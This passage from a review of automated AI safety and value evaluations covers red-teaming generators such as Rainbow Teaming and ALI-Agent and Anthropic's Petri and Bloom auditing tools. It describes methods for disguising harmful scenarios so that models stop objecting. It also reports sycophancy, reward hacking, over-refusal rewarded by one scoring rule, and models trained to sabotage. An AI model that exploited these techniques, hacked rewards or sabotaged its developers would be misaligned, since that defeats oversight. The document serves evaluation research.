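| Dynamic evaluation | Alters prompts at test time to make them harder | 4.7 |

The researchers used the resulting 23,446 prompts to test 49 models. Among the 20 in their main comparison, the share of safe replies ranged from 61.94% for GLM-Z1-32B to 95.31% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Zhu and colleagues say the system needs no human intervention, but people made several of the decisions that shaped the set. When asked to invent categories, the language models gave different ones each time and left gaps, so the researchers had the agent combine the categories of three existing datasets. The deduplication agent tended to treat prompts as duplicates only above a similarity of 0.9. This left many repeats, so the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.75. They also wrote the agents' tools. Even so, the full process succeeded in only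 60% of trials.

Filtration did the most to make the set useful for comparing models. The agent tries each prompt on a random selection of models and drops it if none gives a harmful reply, which removes harmless prompts as well as blunt requests that every model refuses. Skipping this step enlarged the set to 69,436 prompts and reduced the gap between the safest and least safe models from more than 30 points to 12.68. Skipping deduplication instead doubled the set to 46,534 prompts but reduced the gap only slightly, to 27.56 points.

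The same filter makes the scores useless as estimates of how often models cause harm, because it keeps only prompts that have already drawn a harmful reply from at least one model. On those prompts, the 20 models gave harmful replies 16.94% of the time on average. The filter also keeps a harmless prompt if the judge mistakes one reply to it for a harmful one. When the researchers kept only the prompts that drew harmful replies from the most models, the differences between models grew, but the scores became unstable because too few prompts were left. They settled on about 22,500 prompts as the smallest set that gave steady results.

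### Freezing the set or regenerating it

The tester can give every model the same set of generated items or run the generator again for each new model. A reused set is a static dataset and becomes outdated like any other.

In an experiment with Rainbow Teaming, training made a model much safer, but not nearly as safe as a frozen set of test prompts suggested. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the Rainbow Teaming search 15 times against a small Llama 2 model and collected 1,500 prompts. They trained the model to refuse 1,200 of them and kept the other 300 for testing. The success rate of those 300 fell from 92% before training to 0.3% afterwards, so a tester with only the frozen set would have concluded that the weakness was gone. But when the researchers ran the search again on the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts succeeded.

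The success of frozen prompts also depends on which model the search attacked. On average, Rainbow Teaming prompts worked about half as often on other models as on their original target, but results varied widely between models. Prompts found against Llama 2 succeeded 64% of the time on the weaker Mistral 7B, while those found against Mistral succeeded only 1% of the time on Llama 2, so a test set built from a weak model's failures can make a stronger model look almost perfect.

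Regenerating the test items avoids both problems but makes models harder to compare. A strong search may also succeed against every model. The four models in the main Rainbow Teaming experiment ended with attack success rates between 92% and 98%, which leaves little room to rank them.

Some methods keep part of the test fixed and vary the rest. HARM fixes the opening questions and varies only the follow-ups. SafetyFlow keeps its prompts fixed but can disguise or reword them at test time, and a setting controls how often it does so. It can also rebuild part of the set, since producing 5,000 prompts takes about a day. A tester who replaces only some items each time can compare old and new results on the unchanged items.

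### A worked example with 40 cells

Suppose a tester searches for prompts that get a chatbot to flatter the user, and sorts them into an archive of 40 cells, one for each combination of eight kinds of work (such as short stories, business plans and songs) and five ways of asking (such as neutral, proud or anxious). One search collapses onto short stories and returns 200 successful prompts, 40 in each of the five short-story cells. Another returns 40 successful prompts, one in every cell. The tester freezes both sets and gives them to a second chatbot, which flatters on 30% of each (60 of the 200 and 12 of the 40).

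The set of 200 prompts gives a fairly precise result about short stories. The 95% margin of error is about 6 points if the prompts behave like random draws from what the generator would write on that subject. The 40 prompts in each cell are enough to show a large difference between, say, proud and neutral writers. The true margin will be wider if many of the prompts are variations on one original, because 40 near-copies provide little more information than one prompt asked 40 times. The set provides no information about business plans or songs, no matter how many prompts it contains.

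The set of 40 shows that the first chatbot can flatter in every kind of situation on the tester's list. For the second chatbot, it gives a rough overall rate, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and some clues about where the chatbot fails. If 10 of the 12 failures involve anxious or proud users, that pattern is worth following up. But one prompt is not enough to estimate the rate for its cell, and the set is too small to distinguish a chatbot that flatters on 30% of such prompts from one that flatters on 40%.

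Measures of variety in wording may not show how narrow the larger set is. Hong and colleagues point out that a few very different prompts can score as diverse and still miss most of the prompts that would work. Counting filled cells shows the gap but not its cause. The 35 empty cells could mean that the search tried business plans hundreds of times and failed, or that it never tried them, so the tester needs a record of failed attempts as well as successes.

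A tester with room for 200 items would do better to keep five in each cell. That gives 25 prompts for each kind of work and 40 for each way of asking, with an overall margin of error close to that of the collapsed set. The results still would not show how often the second chatbot flatters its real users, because they may send a hundred business plans for every song.

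## Items generated to expose value violations and value conflicts

A *violation item* tests whether a prompt can lead a model to act against an agreed value. Someone decides in advance which replies count as failures, such as flattery, and the generator searches for prompts that produce them. A *conflict item* sets two legitimate values against each other. For example, a user might ask for an opinion of a clumsy poem they will read at their father's funeral tomorrow. Honesty is a reason to point out the clumsy lines, and kindness is a reason to leave them alone. Sensible people would disagree about how to answer, so no reply counts as a failure, and the judge records which value took priority.

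Two chatbots with perfect scores on violation items can still answer the poet differently, because those items don't set honesty against kindness. An ordinary flattery item gives the model no good reason to be dishonest, and an ordinary kindness item gives it no good reason to be harsh. Failures reveal little more about priorities, since a chatbot that praises a bad story may put kindness above honesty or may not have recognized that the story was bad.

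Questionnaires do not show which value a model will sacrifice when two conflict. Ye and colleagues report that models tend to favour universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence, conformity and security, and to reject power and achievement. They add that self-report formats bias answers towards what is socially desirable. Even if the answers are sincere, a model that endorses both benevolence and security could sacrifice either one when they conflict.

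### Stories that lead to a violation

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *DENEVIL*, object to tests that ask a model to judge an action or fill in a questionnaire. Such tests measure whether the model knows the right answer, and a model may simply give the answer its users want to hear. Duan and colleagues want to measure conduct instead, and the conduct they chose is continuing a story. They define a model's conformity to a principle *v* as the average of

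p(v | y)

over prompts *x* and the model's continuations *y* of those prompts, where p(v | y) is the probability, according to a classifier, that the continuation complies with the principle.

To build a prompt, ChatGPT first writes a short, realistic story in which a character breaks a principle, such as the rule against discriminating by nationality. It then splits the story into an opening and the ending that contains the violation. The opening is the first draft of the prompt, and the system improves it by alternating between two steps:

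1. The model receives the opening with an instruction to break the principle, and writes several endings. The classifier keeps the clearest violations.
2. The system looks for a new opening that makes those endings likely without the instruction. A candidate scores well if the model would probably write the endings after it and if the endings would still break the principle.

The search sometimes accepts a worse opening in its early rounds to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre one. Three rounds of the search produced MoralPrompt, a set of 2,397 openings covering 522 principles about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

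Duan and colleagues had 27 models continue each opening ten times. ChatGPT did best, but about 70% of its continuations still broke the principle. In a comparison of four models, scores were much higher on a moral judgement test, and the instruction-tuned models also did well on a questionnaire. The researchers conclude that the models of 2023 could recognise human values but had not internalised them. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025) found the same gap between models' judgements and the text they generate.

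The gap is real, but the 70% rate is hard to interpret as a fact about values. Each prompt is the first half of a story whose second half was a misdeed, and a novelist can end such a story with a theft without approving of theft. GPT-4 did worse than ChatGPT, and the researchers suggest this may be because its more elaborate stories had room for more misdeeds. If so, the measure partly reflects how much plot a model writes. Tailored reminders of which principle to respect in each story lowered ChatGPT's rate only to 57.58%.

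The score is defined as an average over all the prompts a model might receive, but the algorithm keeps openings that lead to violations, so the score also departs from its definition. Duan and colleagues acknowledge as a further limit that they tie each item to a single principle, although people often have to weigh several at once.

### Making the harm less obvious

*ALI-Agent* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to write violation items that resemble ordinary situations. The first stage, emulation, starts from a plain description of misconduct, taken from a dataset such as ETHICS or found by a web search. The system retrieves the most similar case from its record of past successes and gives it to GPT-4 as an example. GPT-4 then writes a realistic scenario containing the misconduct. The target model is then asked whether it agrees with what happens, and a smaller model trained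 for this task classifies the answer.

If the target objects, the second stage begins. GPT-4 uses the objection to identify what revealed the misconduct, then rewrites the scenario so that the harm is less obvious but still present. In one example, a passenger illegally eats on a train in Singapore, and the rewritten version gives the passenger an excuse. The cycle ends when the target agrees or the system reaches its limit of one rewrite for most datasets and five for the harmful requests in AdvBench.

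The main score, "agreeability", is the share of scenarios that the target agrees with, so a lower score is better. These are averages over ten models, all now old:

| Source of the misconduct | Plain description | ALI-Agent scenario |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 19.10% | 36.95% |
| Social Chemistry 101 (everyday social norms) | 25.82% | 59.20% |
| Singapore rail regulations | 15.36% | 42.83% |

On two sets of stereotypes, a hostile instruction placed before the test produced more agreement than ALI-Agent did, so rewriting the scenario does not always work best.

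An item of this kind is valid only if the rewritten scenario still contains the original misconduct. Three computer science students independently compared 200 scenarios, drawn at random from 11,243, with the original misconduct descriptions. They judged whether each scenario was plausible and still contained the misconduct. All three approved more than 85% of the scenarios. However, the students knew what to look for because they had the original descriptions, so their ratings don't show whether someone reading only the scenario would see anything wrong.

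In the original version of one published example, a swimmer causes a scene at a competition to distract the other competitors. In the rewritten version, the swimmer claims an urgent need for the toilet and distracts them "inadvertently". A model that objects to the first version and accepts the second is arguably responding to the absence of intent. Zheng and colleagues also report that an automatic filter rated the rewritten scenarios as less harmful. They take this as evidence that the malice is better hidden, but the filter would give the same result if some of the malice had disappeared.

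The search makes such errors more damaging, because it stops as soon as the target agrees, and a target is likely to agree with a scenario that no longer describes anything wrong. In the worst case, if 15% of the ETHICS scenarios were faulty and GPT-4 agreed with all of them, they would account for more than half of its 27.5% agreeability. Most of these items test whether the model can recognise a disguised wrong, since they call for a verdict, and by Duan and colleagues' standard that is not a test of conduct either. Only the AdvBench items test whether the model will do something harmful.

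### Adding pressure over several turns

*Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the underlying moral problem the same and changes the circumstances using five "stressors": time pressure, emotional distress, moral uncertainty, deception and conflict of interest. A language model rewrites a harmless prompt to include some of these, and a program checks for words that signal them, such as "urgent" for time pressure. Each later turn adds another stressor to the conversation. In the paper's example, someone wants advice on settling a workplace dispute fairly. The stressed version adds that they have five minutes to decide, that one of the people involved is a close friend, and that their manager expects them to take the friend's side.

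Adding one stressor at a time is sensible because it could show which kind of pressure changes a model's behaviour and after how many turns. But the reported results are too inconsistent to use. In one summary, Llama 3 8B has the best mean robustness, at 0.62, and GPT-4o has the worst, at 0.46. In another, GPT-4o scores 0.93 and Llama is last at 0.54. Several tables also contain algebraic symbols in place of measurements.

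The scoring rule has its own problem. The robustness index is

max(0, 1 − D + F)

where D combines harmful advice and toxic wording, and F rises with the number of stock refusal phrases in the reply. A harmless reply that refuses to help therefore scores higher than a harmless reply that helps, although refusing to advise on a workplace dispute is a poor response. The researchers answer that blanket refusal would show up in the pattern of scores across prompts, but the index still rewards it.

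The pressure also changes what the item tests, because once the friend and the manager are involved, fairness competes with loyalty and with duty to an employer. A judge looking for harmful advice and refusals cannot record which value the reply favoured.

### Conflicts as a test of the rules

Several developers write a *model specification*, a document that sets out how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated conflict items to find places where these specifications contradict themselves or give no guidance. They drew 150,000 random pairs from the 3,307 values that Anthropic's researchers had found in conversations with Claude. For each pair, one of three models (two versions of Claude and OpenAI's o3) wrote a user request in which the two values conflict, then two more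 versions in which the user clearly favours one of the values. In one item, a user who will address the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve costs.

After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios, including a subset of about 300,000 that were reasonably distinct. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI replied in free text. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described possible replies on a scale for each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and then matched each actual reply to a point on both scales.

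Disagreement is measured as the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores for whichever value divides the models more. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six models score 2 and six score 5. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models, and removing near-duplicates left 43,960.

The researchers then checked replies from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three judge models voted on each reply, and the researchers counted a scenario as a joint failure if the majority judged each of the five replies to be a violation or a doubtful case. Joint failures made up 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and 5.1% of those on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The rate rose from 0.7% in the scenarios with the least disagreement to 9.7% in those with the most.

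One would expect the reverse from a clear set of rules, because when five models reply in very different ways, at least one reply should be more likely to be acceptable. If all five still fail, the rules may leave no acceptable reply. The paper's example is OpenAI's instruction to assume the user's best intentions, which can conflict with its safety rules. When a request may be legitimate research, refusing it breaks the instruction, but fulfilling it may break the safety rules.

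The judges are less reliable. They agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.42), and Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% of the replies it saw, against about 36% for each of the other two. In the scenarios where the models disagreed most, all five replies failed in 9.7% of cases by majority vote, but in 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough to fail a reply. It is therefore clearer that such failures increase with disagreement among the models than how common they are. Sensitive topics could also explain part of the increase, since they might both divide the models and make the judges stricter.

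The same items gave a rough picture of each company's priorities. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth, and OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency. However, the list of values came from Claude's conversations, Claude models wrote about two-thirds of the requests, and Claude 4 Opus identified the values in the replies. A judge model from another company might find different patterns.

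Random pairing also produces some items that are not real conflicts. In one, a user asks for a meme that will attract teenagers to vaping. In another, an undecided voter asks which presidential candidate to choose, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 each named one. Most people would see a right answer in both cases, so these are violation items. They are still useful for finding failures, but a tester measuring a model's priorities should remove them first.

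### Choosing questions because models disagree

*AdAEM* (2025) uses an algorithm that generates questions and keeps extending them to reveal where models differ. It argues that old or generic questions bring out only the values that all developers train for, such as harmlessness, so every model looks alike. Jiang and colleagues instead match new items to each model's level of value conformity. *Value Compass Benchmarks* found that a static test gave almost identical value scores to o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, while newly generated items separated them clearly.

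Selecting items on which models disagree makes small differences easier to detect, but it also makes the models look more different than they are. If two chatbots would give the same advice on 95 topics out of 100 and the generator concentrates on the other five, they will seem to disagree about most things. Such a test can show which way two models differ, but not how often a user would notice.

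### Conflicts drawn from a theory of values

Conflict items can also come from psychological theory. Schwartz's theory arranges the ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and opposed values across from each other. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) took 12 opposed pairs, such as power and universalism, and wrote a public, a professional and a personal scenario for each. GPT-4o turned the 36 scenarios into 1,440 questions. Ten models answered these and a 40-item questionnaire, giving 14,800 responses. GPT-4o then scored each response from 1 to 6 for how strongly it expressed the value in question. Its scores correlated with those of three human raters about as well as the raters' scores correlated with each other.

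The models' priorities changed between the questionnaire and the dilemmas. Benevolence and tradition rose in all ten models, by an average of 0.64 and 0.78 points relative to the other values. Conformity fell by an average of 0.99 and universalism by 0.53. The researchers describe this as a move from ideals to pragmatism. For a typical value, 7.8 of the ten models moved in the same direction. Random movement would give an average of about 6.2, so the models agreed more than chance would predict, but less strongly than 7.8 suggests. For security and achievement, they split evenly.

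Second, assigning a model a role easily changes the result. A model asked to argue for one side of a dilemma expressed that side's value more strongly than under a neutral prompt, and less strongly when asked to argue for the opposite side. This held in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. Telling GPT-5.2 or Qwen3-Max to live by a single supreme principle put that value first every time, even when it was power or hedonism, which normally ranked near the bottom. This mostly shows that models follow instructions, as an actor or a debater does.

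Getting a model to follow a whole ranking of values is harder. Mahajan and colleagues instructed models to follow the ranking of 16 values that the models themselves had stated. The models' choices often matched the ranking less well than they had before the instruction, and this happened consistently with Claude models.

The third finding is that this flexibility has limits. When the prompt demanded an immediate and binding choice, security rose and hedonism fell in all ten models. Tradition, which had risen greatly between the questionnaire and the dilemmas, fell in nine. Three versions of the demand, from mild to severe, had similar effects on the one model tested. The researchers also invited the models to criticise each value. All ten still spoke neutrally or well of self-direction and universalism, but became negative about six other values, including achievement and tradition.

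The choice of pairs limits what these rankings can show. Universalism is paired only with power and achievement, so no item tests it against security. Nor is it paired with benevolence, its neighbour on the circle, so no item sets fairness to strangers against loyalty to a friend, a familiar moral dilemma. Because some pairs of values are never compared directly, the ranking of all ten depends on GPT-4o's scores being comparable across scenarios that involve different values.

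### From a choice to a stable value

When a chatbot comforts a grieving poet instead of being frank, that one choice may not show that it generally puts kindness before frankness, because choices also shift with details unrelated to kindness. Shen and colleagues obtained models' answers to value questions in three ways: from the probability of the option's letter, the probability of the whole answer, and the text the model wrote. All three gave unstable results when the researchers changed the prompt's style, reversed the order of the options, or replaced the letters with numbers.

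The answer options also affect the results. When Mahajan and colleagues let models answer "depends" or "equal preference" in abstract comparisons, the models did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time. A test with only two options makes many of these near-ties look like preferences. Mahajan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models moved from "protective" to "personal" values when they no longer had to pick one of two options.

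Defenders of generated dilemmas can argue that testers should not rely on a single choice. Suppose a chatbot chooses kindness over honesty in 60% of conflicts between the two. A tester would learn almost nothing from one dilemma, but could use 400 independent dilemmas to estimate that rate with a margin of error of about 5 points. If the wording favours kindness in some items and honesty in others, the effects largely cancel. This is the best argument for generating items, because no team could write thousands of varied dilemmas by hand for every pair of values. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) applies the same idea to stated values, averaging a model's answers over several phrasings before comparing them with its choices of action.

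Averaging removes only the errors that differ from item to item. A model's preference for the first option averages out if the tester swaps the order in half the items. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of forcing a choice, because every item forces one, or the influence of a generator that always makes the honest option sound cold. Shen and colleagues found weak correlations between models' survey answers and their ratings of actions even after averaging over all their prompt styles and option formats.

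Two different patterns of behavior can also produce the same stable average. The chatbot that puts kindness first 60% of the time may lean slightly that way in every setting, or it may always be kind about personal matters and always frank about work, in a test where 60% of the dilemmas are personal. Adding more dilemmas in the same proportions would give about 60% in either case, while changing the proportions would change the average only in the second. To distinguish the two, the tester has to compare results across settings, which is easy when each item is labeled with its setting, as the public, professional and personal scenarios are.

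The most direct check of a value ranking is whether it predicts behavior on new questions. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, a post on the Alignment Forum, built a ranking for each model from the 43,960 high-disagreement questions and used it to try to predict the model's behavior on a different set. The rankings sometimes predicted behavior in settings unrelated to safety, but not consistently. Random effects of wording should have largely cancelled out across so many varied questions, so the inconsistency suggests that some of the priorities were specific to the original kind of question.

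## Test suites generated from a description of a behaviour

Most of the generators described so far produce only one kind of test, such as jailbreaks or stories that lead to a misdeed. Anthropic has released two free tools, Petri (October 2025) and Bloom (December 2025), that can in principle test for any behaviour a researcher can describe in ordinary language. Existing language models then write the test, simulate the user and score the replies.

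### Petri explores, Bloom measures

Petri starts from a *seed instruction*, a short description of a situation to test the target model in. Another model, the *auditor*, acts out the situation by writing the user's messages and making up the results of any tools the target uses, such as a file search. If a conversation isn't productive, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. A judge then scores the transcript for many kinds of bad behaviour, so Petri can catch problems that nobody was looking for.

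Average Petri scores are hard to interpret on their own. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), researchers ran each target model through 181 seed instructions with two auditors and three judges, producing 1,086 sets of scores per model. They caution that the scores are meaningful mainly in comparison with other models' scores, because their absolute level depends on how many of the situations could bring out the behaviour. If only ten of the 181 could bring out flattery, a model's average flattery score will be low even if it flatters in all ten.

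Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) tests for one named behaviour at a time. It generates many scenarios around that behaviour and reports the *elicitation rate*, here the share of conversations that the judge scores at 7 or more out of 10. Unlike Petri, it does not rewind conversations. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), an outside benchmark, takes scenarios from both tools and adds hand-written ones based on documented incidents.

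### Four stages, from description to score

One of Bloom's first tests was for *delusional sycophancy*, in which a model validates and worsens a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs instead of bringing the conversation back to reality. For example, a model might encourage a user who believes they can communicate telepathically with their pet.

In the first stage, *understanding*, a model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour and any example transcripts. This test used two transcripts, both real cases of sycophancy about health. The model then writes a fuller account of how the behaviour appears and why it matters. Bloom passes this account to the later stages, partly to keep the models there from refusing the work.

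In the second stage, *ideation*, a model writes the scenarios. Each one describes the situation, the user's character, the target's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before the conversation) and an example of how the behaviour might appear. A diversity setting controls the share of scenarios that are original. At 0.2, a suite of 50 has ten original scenarios and four variations on each.

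In the third stage, *rollout*, a model plays the pet owner for up to five turns and adapts to the target's replies. It can end the conversation early if it decides that the target has shown the behaviour. In the last stage, *judgment*, a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for delusional sycophancy and rates secondary qualities such as realism. A "meta-judge" then reads the scores and summaries for the whole suite and writes a report.

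Gupta and colleagues ran three suites of 100 conversations on each of 16 models, using Claude Opus 4.1 for every evaluator role. According to Anthropic, the elicitation rate was 0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 2% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All these models are now old.

A model wrote these scenarios to draw the behaviour out, and the model playing the user was told the aim, so the 88% is not a rate for real users. Gupta and colleagues say that Bloom runs its scenarios naturally, without steering, but also that the rollout model "tries to elicit the behavior". Researchers can limit what the model playing the user is told. *Story Imprinting* (2026) used Bloom to test whether models give harmful advice after a rude message, and its auditor was told only to act as a normal user and be rude once.

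### Reproducing the recipe instead of the items

Bloom writes new scenarios on every run, and the conversations depend on the target's replies, so a second laboratory can't repeat the same items as it could with a static dataset. It can repeat the procedure by using the same *seed configuration*, a file that contains all the choices that shape a suite, including the description of the behaviour, the example transcripts, the model used at each stage, the number of turns and the diversity setting. Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to always cite a Bloom result together with this file, since a rate of 40% under one configuration may be 10% under another.

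This arrangement assumes that two suites from one configuration measure the same thing. The elicitation rate mostly varied little across repeated suites, which supports the assumption. Individual scenarios were less stable. When the researchers ran each of 50 scenarios five times, those with very high or very low average scores gave consistent results, but those in the middle could score high on one run and low on another.

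Unlike a list of prompts, a recipe for generating them can also become impossible to repeat exactly if a company withdraws one of the commercial models it uses.

The 2026 version of Bloom brings back some of the fixed list. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported that in May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to a nonprofit that specialises in AI evaluation, which Anthropic said would keep the tool independent of any AI laboratory. Petri 3.0, released at the same time, integrated Bloom and separated the auditor from the target so that users can modify each one. An add-on called Dish runs the target with the software and system prompt it would have in real use.

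Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* now runs Bloom's scenarios through Petri's auditor and judge. It saves the scenarios as text files, so a researcher can edit them, remove some and reuse the rest in later tests. Every model then starts from the same situations, although the conversations still differ.

In the new version, a model also writes the scoring rubric, so regenerating a suite from scratch can change the scoring rule as well as the prompts. The rubric has four score bands (1–2, 3–4, 5–7 and 8–10). A score of 7 counted as a success in the 2025 results but now falls in the second-highest band, so old and new elicitation rates may not be comparable even with the same threshold.

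### Models told to misbehave

Nobody knows how often a given model really validates delusions, so Gupta and colleagues could not check Bloom against a true rate and used known-groups validation. They wrote a system prompt for each of ten quirks, such as flattering the user or defending the dignity of inanimate objects, telling a Claude model to behave that way. For each quirk, they ran 50 conversations with the system prompt and 50 with the same model without it, and repeated this three times. The models conducting and judging the conversations could not see the system prompt.

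Bloom distinguished the prompted model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten quirks, and example transcripts made little difference. The elicitation rate for defending objects rose from almost nothing in the ordinary model to about 70% in the prompted one, and the rate for deferring to users who are wrong rose from almost nothing to about 44%. The model prompted to flatter scored close to 100%, although the meta-judge also found significant flattery in the ordinary model.

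The exception was self-promotion. With example transcripts, the ordinary model scored about 65% and the prompted one about 57%. The researchers read the transcripts and concluded that the ordinary model already promoted itself about as much as the prompted one. If they are right, the failure came from the choice of groups, not from Bloom. But they reached this explanation after seeing the result, and nobody outside the team checked the transcripts.

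Nine out of ten is a good result, but the test was easy because the researchers used the same description of each quirk to instruct the model and to generate the scenarios. A value that a model has picked up in training comes with no such description. It may appear only in certain settings, or in a form that the person writing a description for the test didn't think of.

Models trained to misbehave are a harder test. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used models trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models with hidden behaviours, some of them trained on thousands of generated documents that describe the behaviour. In both cases, researchers still chose the flaws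 and trained them into the models.

Auditors have missed behaviour that nobody planted. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had used Petri in assessing every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has since added tests that directly target the behaviours involved in the incidents, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Bloom can produce a targeted suite in a few days, but someone must first know which behaviour to describe.

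### Agreement with people and with an earlier test

To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours by hand and compared their scores with the scores 11 models gave. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two judges rank the transcripts in the same order.

| Judge | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 |
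| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 |

With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around Opus 4.1's correlation of 0.86 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92, which is enough to show that it was a useful judge but not that it was better than Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by correcting mistakes that these two models made, which they say probably helped both. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high could have a perfect Spearman correlation while greatly inflating the elicitation rate. Opus 4.1 and the human scorers agreed best on transcripts with very low or very high scores, which makes this problem somewhat less worrying.

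They also compared Bloom with an earlier test of *self-preferential bias*, a model's tendency to favour itself when it should judge neutrally. For example, a model might have to pick the best of several poems, one of them labelled as its own. Anthropic had already ranked four Claude models on this bias for its report on Sonnet 4.5, and Bloom ranked them in the same order. Two random rankings of four models would match one time in 24, so the match is unlikely to be chance. However, the researchers had given Bloom four example transcripts in the format of the earlier test. The match therefore shows that Bloom can rebuild a known test, which is weaker evidence of concurrent validity than agreement with an independent test.

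Bloom's rates can overstate bias because it counts any choice of the model's own item as bias, whatever the reason. A model choosing at random among three equally good poems, one of them its own, would score 33%. The earlier test avoided this by measuring how much more often a model chose an item when it carried the model's name.

### How the evaluator changes the score

Models write and run the test, so replacing one of them can change the result even if the model being tested stays the same. To study the model that writes the scenarios, Gupta and colleagues had four models each write 100 political questions for a test of political bias. GPT-5's questions were almost all neutral. Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a Democratic slant, and Kimi K2 wrote far more conservative-slanted questions than the other three. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi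 K2 mostly asked about policy.

Such differences could change the test result. For example, a chatbot that answers neutral questions fairly but agrees with whatever a partisan user says would look unbiased in a suite written by GPT-5.

Adding one example question from each side of politics made the generated questions more partisan in both directions, and letting the writer consult the two American parties' websites made them mostly neutral. The Bloom report is inconsistent about reasoning effort. Its main text describes the effect on the questions as negligible, but according to its appendix, turning reasoning off produced an almost perfect balance between left and right.

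The choice of model to play the user also affects the results. The researchers had four models play the user in the same 50 scenarios for each of three quirks, and Opus 4.1 judged all the conversations. For one quirk, growing peppier as a conversation goes on, the prompted and ordinary models differed by about one point out of ten when GPT-5 played the user and by about six points with the other three. A tester who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk was barely present.

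Changes like these are less serious if they shift every model's score together and leave the ranking unchanged. Gupta and colleagues tested this on self-preferential bias with Kendall's W, which is 1 when several rankings are identical and 0 when they don't agree at all. For the four Claude models, W was 0.66 across different numbers of example transcripts, 0.63 across different conversation lengths, and only 0.38 across four levels of reasoning effort for the evaluator. The researchers conclude that the rankings are mostly robust to the first two settings and more sensitive to the third.

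Even the higher figures, 0.66 and 0.63, suggest only that Bloom reliably picked out Sonnet 4.5 as the least biased model, not that it could rank the other three. Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias under nearly every setting. If one of four models always ranks last for bias, W is at least 0.6, and it averages about 0.7 when the other three are in random order. The 0.38 is too low for Sonnet 4.5 to have ranked last at all four levels of reasoning effort, although the report says it remained the least biased.

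### Outside tests in 2026

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested how much Petri's scores depend on the auditor. They had two models audit two targets for sycophancy (supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user) and *reward hacking* (using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks). Each average below comes from 20 conversations, which three judge models scored from 1 to 10.

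| Behaviour | Target | GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor | Grok 4.5 as auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.70 | 7.40 |
| Sycophancy | Grok 4.5 | 3.35 | 2.35 |
| Reward hacking | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.68 | 3.85 |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.5 | 1.70 | 4.78 |

DeepSeek scored as more sycophantic than Grok with both auditors, but the gap was twice as large when Grok was the auditor. A tester using GPT-5.6 would have concluded that neither target had much of a problem with reward hacking.

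The auditor's reading material made an even larger difference. When Grok audited another copy of Grok for reward hacking, the average score was 4.78 with no extra material. It fell to 1.32 when the auditor could draw on a real codebase, and rose to 9.07 when it could read records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark. Most of the rise came from the benchmark's abstract, which the researchers included with the records. With a different description of reward hacking, the records had no clear effect.

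Slater and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall in the score. The codebase may have made the auditor less inventive, so that the lower score misses real misbehaviour. Or it may have made the scenarios more realistic and the target better behaved, which would make the lower score more accurate. Their experiment can't show which explanation is right. They advise researchers to try several auditors in a pilot before relying on any one of them.

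Running many conversations doesn't remove this kind of uncertainty, and it can make a result look more precise than it is. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports 1,500 Petri audits for each version of a model, from 100 seed instructions for each of 15 kinds of failure. Scores within one kind of failure tend to be similar, so the audits carry less information than 1,500 independent ones would.

Bloom's scenarios can also leave out most of the world. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) extended Bloom to set its scenarios in 12 countries and compared the results with those from scenarios that named no country. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for political bias fell from 8.78 out of 10 without a country to an average of 2.72 with one, while Kimi K2's score for carrying out secret sabotage when instructed rose from 4.67 to 8.31. Each score without a country comes from only nine conversations, but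 the change for Sonnet 4.5 is much too large to be due to chance.

The change in Sonnet 4.5's score has at least two possible causes. When no country was specified, the political questions were largely about the divide between American conservatives and progressives, while those set outside the West brought in religion and colonial history. Sonnet 4.5 may handle those subjects more neutrally, or the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, may be worse at recognising bias in unfamiliar politics.

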